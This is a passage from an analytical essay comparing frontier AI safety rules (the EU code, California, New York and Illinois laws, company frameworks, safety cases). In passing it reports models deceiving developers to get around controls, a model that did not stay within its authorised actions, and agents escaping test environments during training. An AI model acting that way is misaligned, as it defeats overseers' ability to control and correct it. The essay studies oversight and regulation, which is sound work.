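3. Test the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and work out how each scenario could unfold.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, after adding a safety margin.
6. Go ahead only if it is. Otherwise the developer has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

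The code requires the modelling and estimation to be "state of the art". Its glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but does not specify a method. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as state of the art for AI risk.

Developers may also give their estimates in words, such as "unlikely" or "high". Two developers can mean very different probabilities by the same word, so the AI Office would have to look at the evidence behind each estimate.

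The safety margin is a more promising idea. It has to allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do, for improvements after the test, and for how accurate similar past assessments were. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test on a model every six months and plans to add safeguards when it scores 100. If scores double every four months, the score could rise 2.8-fold between two tests, so the developer should add the safeguards at about 35.

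Developers must also send the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If NASA had written down in 1981 how much seal erosion would ground the Shuttle, its managers would have found it harder to accept slightly more damage after each flight.

Developers must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody qualified, they must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.

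### Holding developers to their own promises

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. They must follow the framework and not make misleading statements about it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

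But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, objects that nobody would routinely check what developers report. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

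The first version of New York's AI safety bill required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The bill that the legislature passed still had annual safety reviews and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law has neither the auditors nor the larger fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. New York's main addition is a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

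Illinois restored the requirement for an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits don't start until 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a framework also starts then.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on a developer's compliance. The auditor will mostly compare a company's actions with the company's own document, whereas a reactor inspector can check a plant against limits set by the regulator. An AI auditor could therefore find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but might have no grounds to object that the test was too easy.

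### Which incidents developers must report

California and New York recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a death, an injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these laws only if it fell into the fourth category. By contrast, the NRC runs a precursor programme for reactors to look for warning signs in events that hurt nobody.

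The European code is better in this respect. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and look for its root cause. They must also consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess a model because of one. Oddly, though, the code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but ten to report a death.

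New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15 days. Developers in Illinois will report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A short deadline is useful if other developers are running similar tests, because a warning could reach them before they have a similar incident. However, the California and New York laws let officials pass reports to other government bodies but do not require them to warn other companies.

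### How a capability threshold works

Most large developers had their own frameworks before any law required them. These usually rely on *capability thresholds*. A developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model. If the model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the safeguards must be in place before development or release can proceed.

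This approach avoids estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A town can decide to close its flood gates whenever the river rises above four metres without knowing how often that will happen. Similarly, a developer only needs to test what its model can do, not predict how many terrorists will want a weapon next year.

Developers still have to estimate the probability of disaster when they choose safeguards, even though the threshold was supposed to make that unnecessary. For example, if a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and criminals send 1,000 of them a year, ten will get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely each one is to end in disaster.

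Thresholds also cover only the dangers someone has thought to define. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

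A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops, a careless one may build the dangerous system first. But if the two leading developers are level, such a rule stops neither of them, however dangerous both think the next model is. It also makes the decision to stop depend on a judgement about competitors, which a company under commercial pressure can easily get wrong in its own favour. The European code has no exception for companies that are behind, although its signatories still decide what risk is acceptable.

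OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers disasters that cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which are larger than those the American laws cover.

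In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

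In the August statement, OpenAI acted when it couldn't show that its model was safe, whereas *Challenger*'s engineers had been expected to prove that a launch was unsafe. But even the highest designation allowed a release under restrictions, and outsiders have to trust that those restrictions are strong enough.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This reason concerns the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds are mostly about what a model can do. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if only one ignores its instructions. The European code allows developers to include such tendencies in their thresholds but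 doesn't require it.

The decision is also some evidence that a company will give up a release for safety reasons. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because OpenAI was under public pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and because a company can release a shelved model later.

### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator.

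After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore platform, in which the operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has controlled the risks.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, so developers of more capable models will have to rely on the other three, which are harder to test.

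A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover an agent that escapes while its developer is still training or testing it, as agents did in 2026. Requiring a case during training would close that gap. A developer that wants to continue a training run for another month might claim in its case that the agent can't leave its test environment without setting off an alarm. The evidence could include a red team's attempts to get out and a drill that measured how long staff took to stop the run. If the red team escaped unnoticed, the case would fail and the run would stop.

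A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it should have revealed the danger, but that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

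OpenAI's proposal would be most useful if someone outside the company could reject the case for continuing the run. Otherwise, the people who want to continue it would be judging their own argument.

### Would these rules correct an underestimate?

None of these instruments deals well with all three of the ways in which planners underestimate a rare failure.

| Instrument | Imagining new failures | Estimating honestly | Acting on the estimate |
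|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Fairly well, through scenarios and open-ended tests | Partly, since words are enough | Well on paper, but the developer decides what is acceptable |
| California and New York | Poorly, since developers choose the thresholds | Partly, through a ban on misleading statements | Only as far as the developer has promised |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Poorly | Better, if auditors see the evidence | Auditors can discover broken promises |
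| Company thresholds | Poorly, beyond the dangers already listed | They mostly avoid the question | Well, until the company changes its policy |
| Safety cases for training | Depends on who reviews them | Well, if the reviewer is independent | Well, if the reviewer can stop the run |

The first column is the weakest. The European code comes closest to forcing developers to look for new failures, but they write their own scenarios and decide how many are "appropriate". A developer could comply by describing the same few cyberattacks each year. A regulator could reduce this problem by adding scenarios from outsiders, as the US Treasury does when it asks insurers to estimate the cost of a hypothetical bombing.

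### Too weak or too costly?

Critics who want stronger rules point to requirements that California lawmakers dropped. In 2024, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53, the law that replaced it, a "weaker sequel".

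The size of the fines supports this criticism. For the smallest company covered by California's main duties, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year, skipping it and paying an occasional fine is cheaper, unless the company also fears lawsuits or bad publicity. The maximum European fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as high.

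Other critics think the rules burden companies for the sake of speculative harms. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against SB 1047 that lawmakers should regulate applications, not a general-purpose technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb and whose maker can't prevent every bad use. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The White House has also issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

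These objections apply more strongly to SB 1047 and the European code than to the American laws enacted so far. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so most of the extra cost is paperwork and reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests they can afford an annual audit, but it may also mean they don't expect the auditors to demand much.

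Ng's argument is strongest for uses that a developer can't see or influence. It is weaker for an agent that escapes during the developer's own tests, because no customer has applied the technology yet.

From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents that developers have reported. If the first summary is empty, it will be hard to tell whether the models behaved well or their failures fell outside the definition of a critical incident.
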